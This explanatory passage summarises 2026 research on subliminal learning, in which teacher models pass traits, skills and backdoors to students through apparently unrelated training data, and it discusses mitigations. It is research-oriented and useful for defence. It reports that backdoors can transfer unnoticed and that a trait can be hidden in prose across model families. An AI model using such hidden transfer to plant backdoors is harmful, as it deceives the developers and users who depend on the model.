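*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation for language models. A trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and shifting a student's activity in that direction makes the teacher's numbers slightly easier to predict. Researchers could not produce some traits, such as a love of raccoons or giraffes, by shifting a model's activity in the corresponding direction, and those traits also failed to pass to students. The directions worked best on text from the same model, which would explain why transfer between different models is weaker.

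Researchers disagree about whether teacher and student must start training from the same random parameters for transfer to occur. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must. Two months later, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found some transfer in every combination of models it tested, including those with different starting parameters, training data or size. The second study provides stronger evidence because it varied these factors directly. Sharing starting parameters seems to strengthen transfer greatly, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

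A teacher model can pass on more than a harmless preference for cats in this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in words and had it answer a general set of instructions. A student with the same base model got better at counting letters after training on those answers, while a comparison student stayed at 26.6% accuracy. The paper reports that backdoors can pass to a student too. A developer who trains a new model on an older one's output could therefore copy a backdoor without knowing that either model has one.

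*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites earlier experiments showing that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text can destroy the signal. But shuffling a computer program breaks it. Using a teacher from a different model family is more practical, and it removed most of the effect in the cat experiment. It may protect less well when the data is ordinary prose, because one method that hides a trait in natural language has worked across model families.
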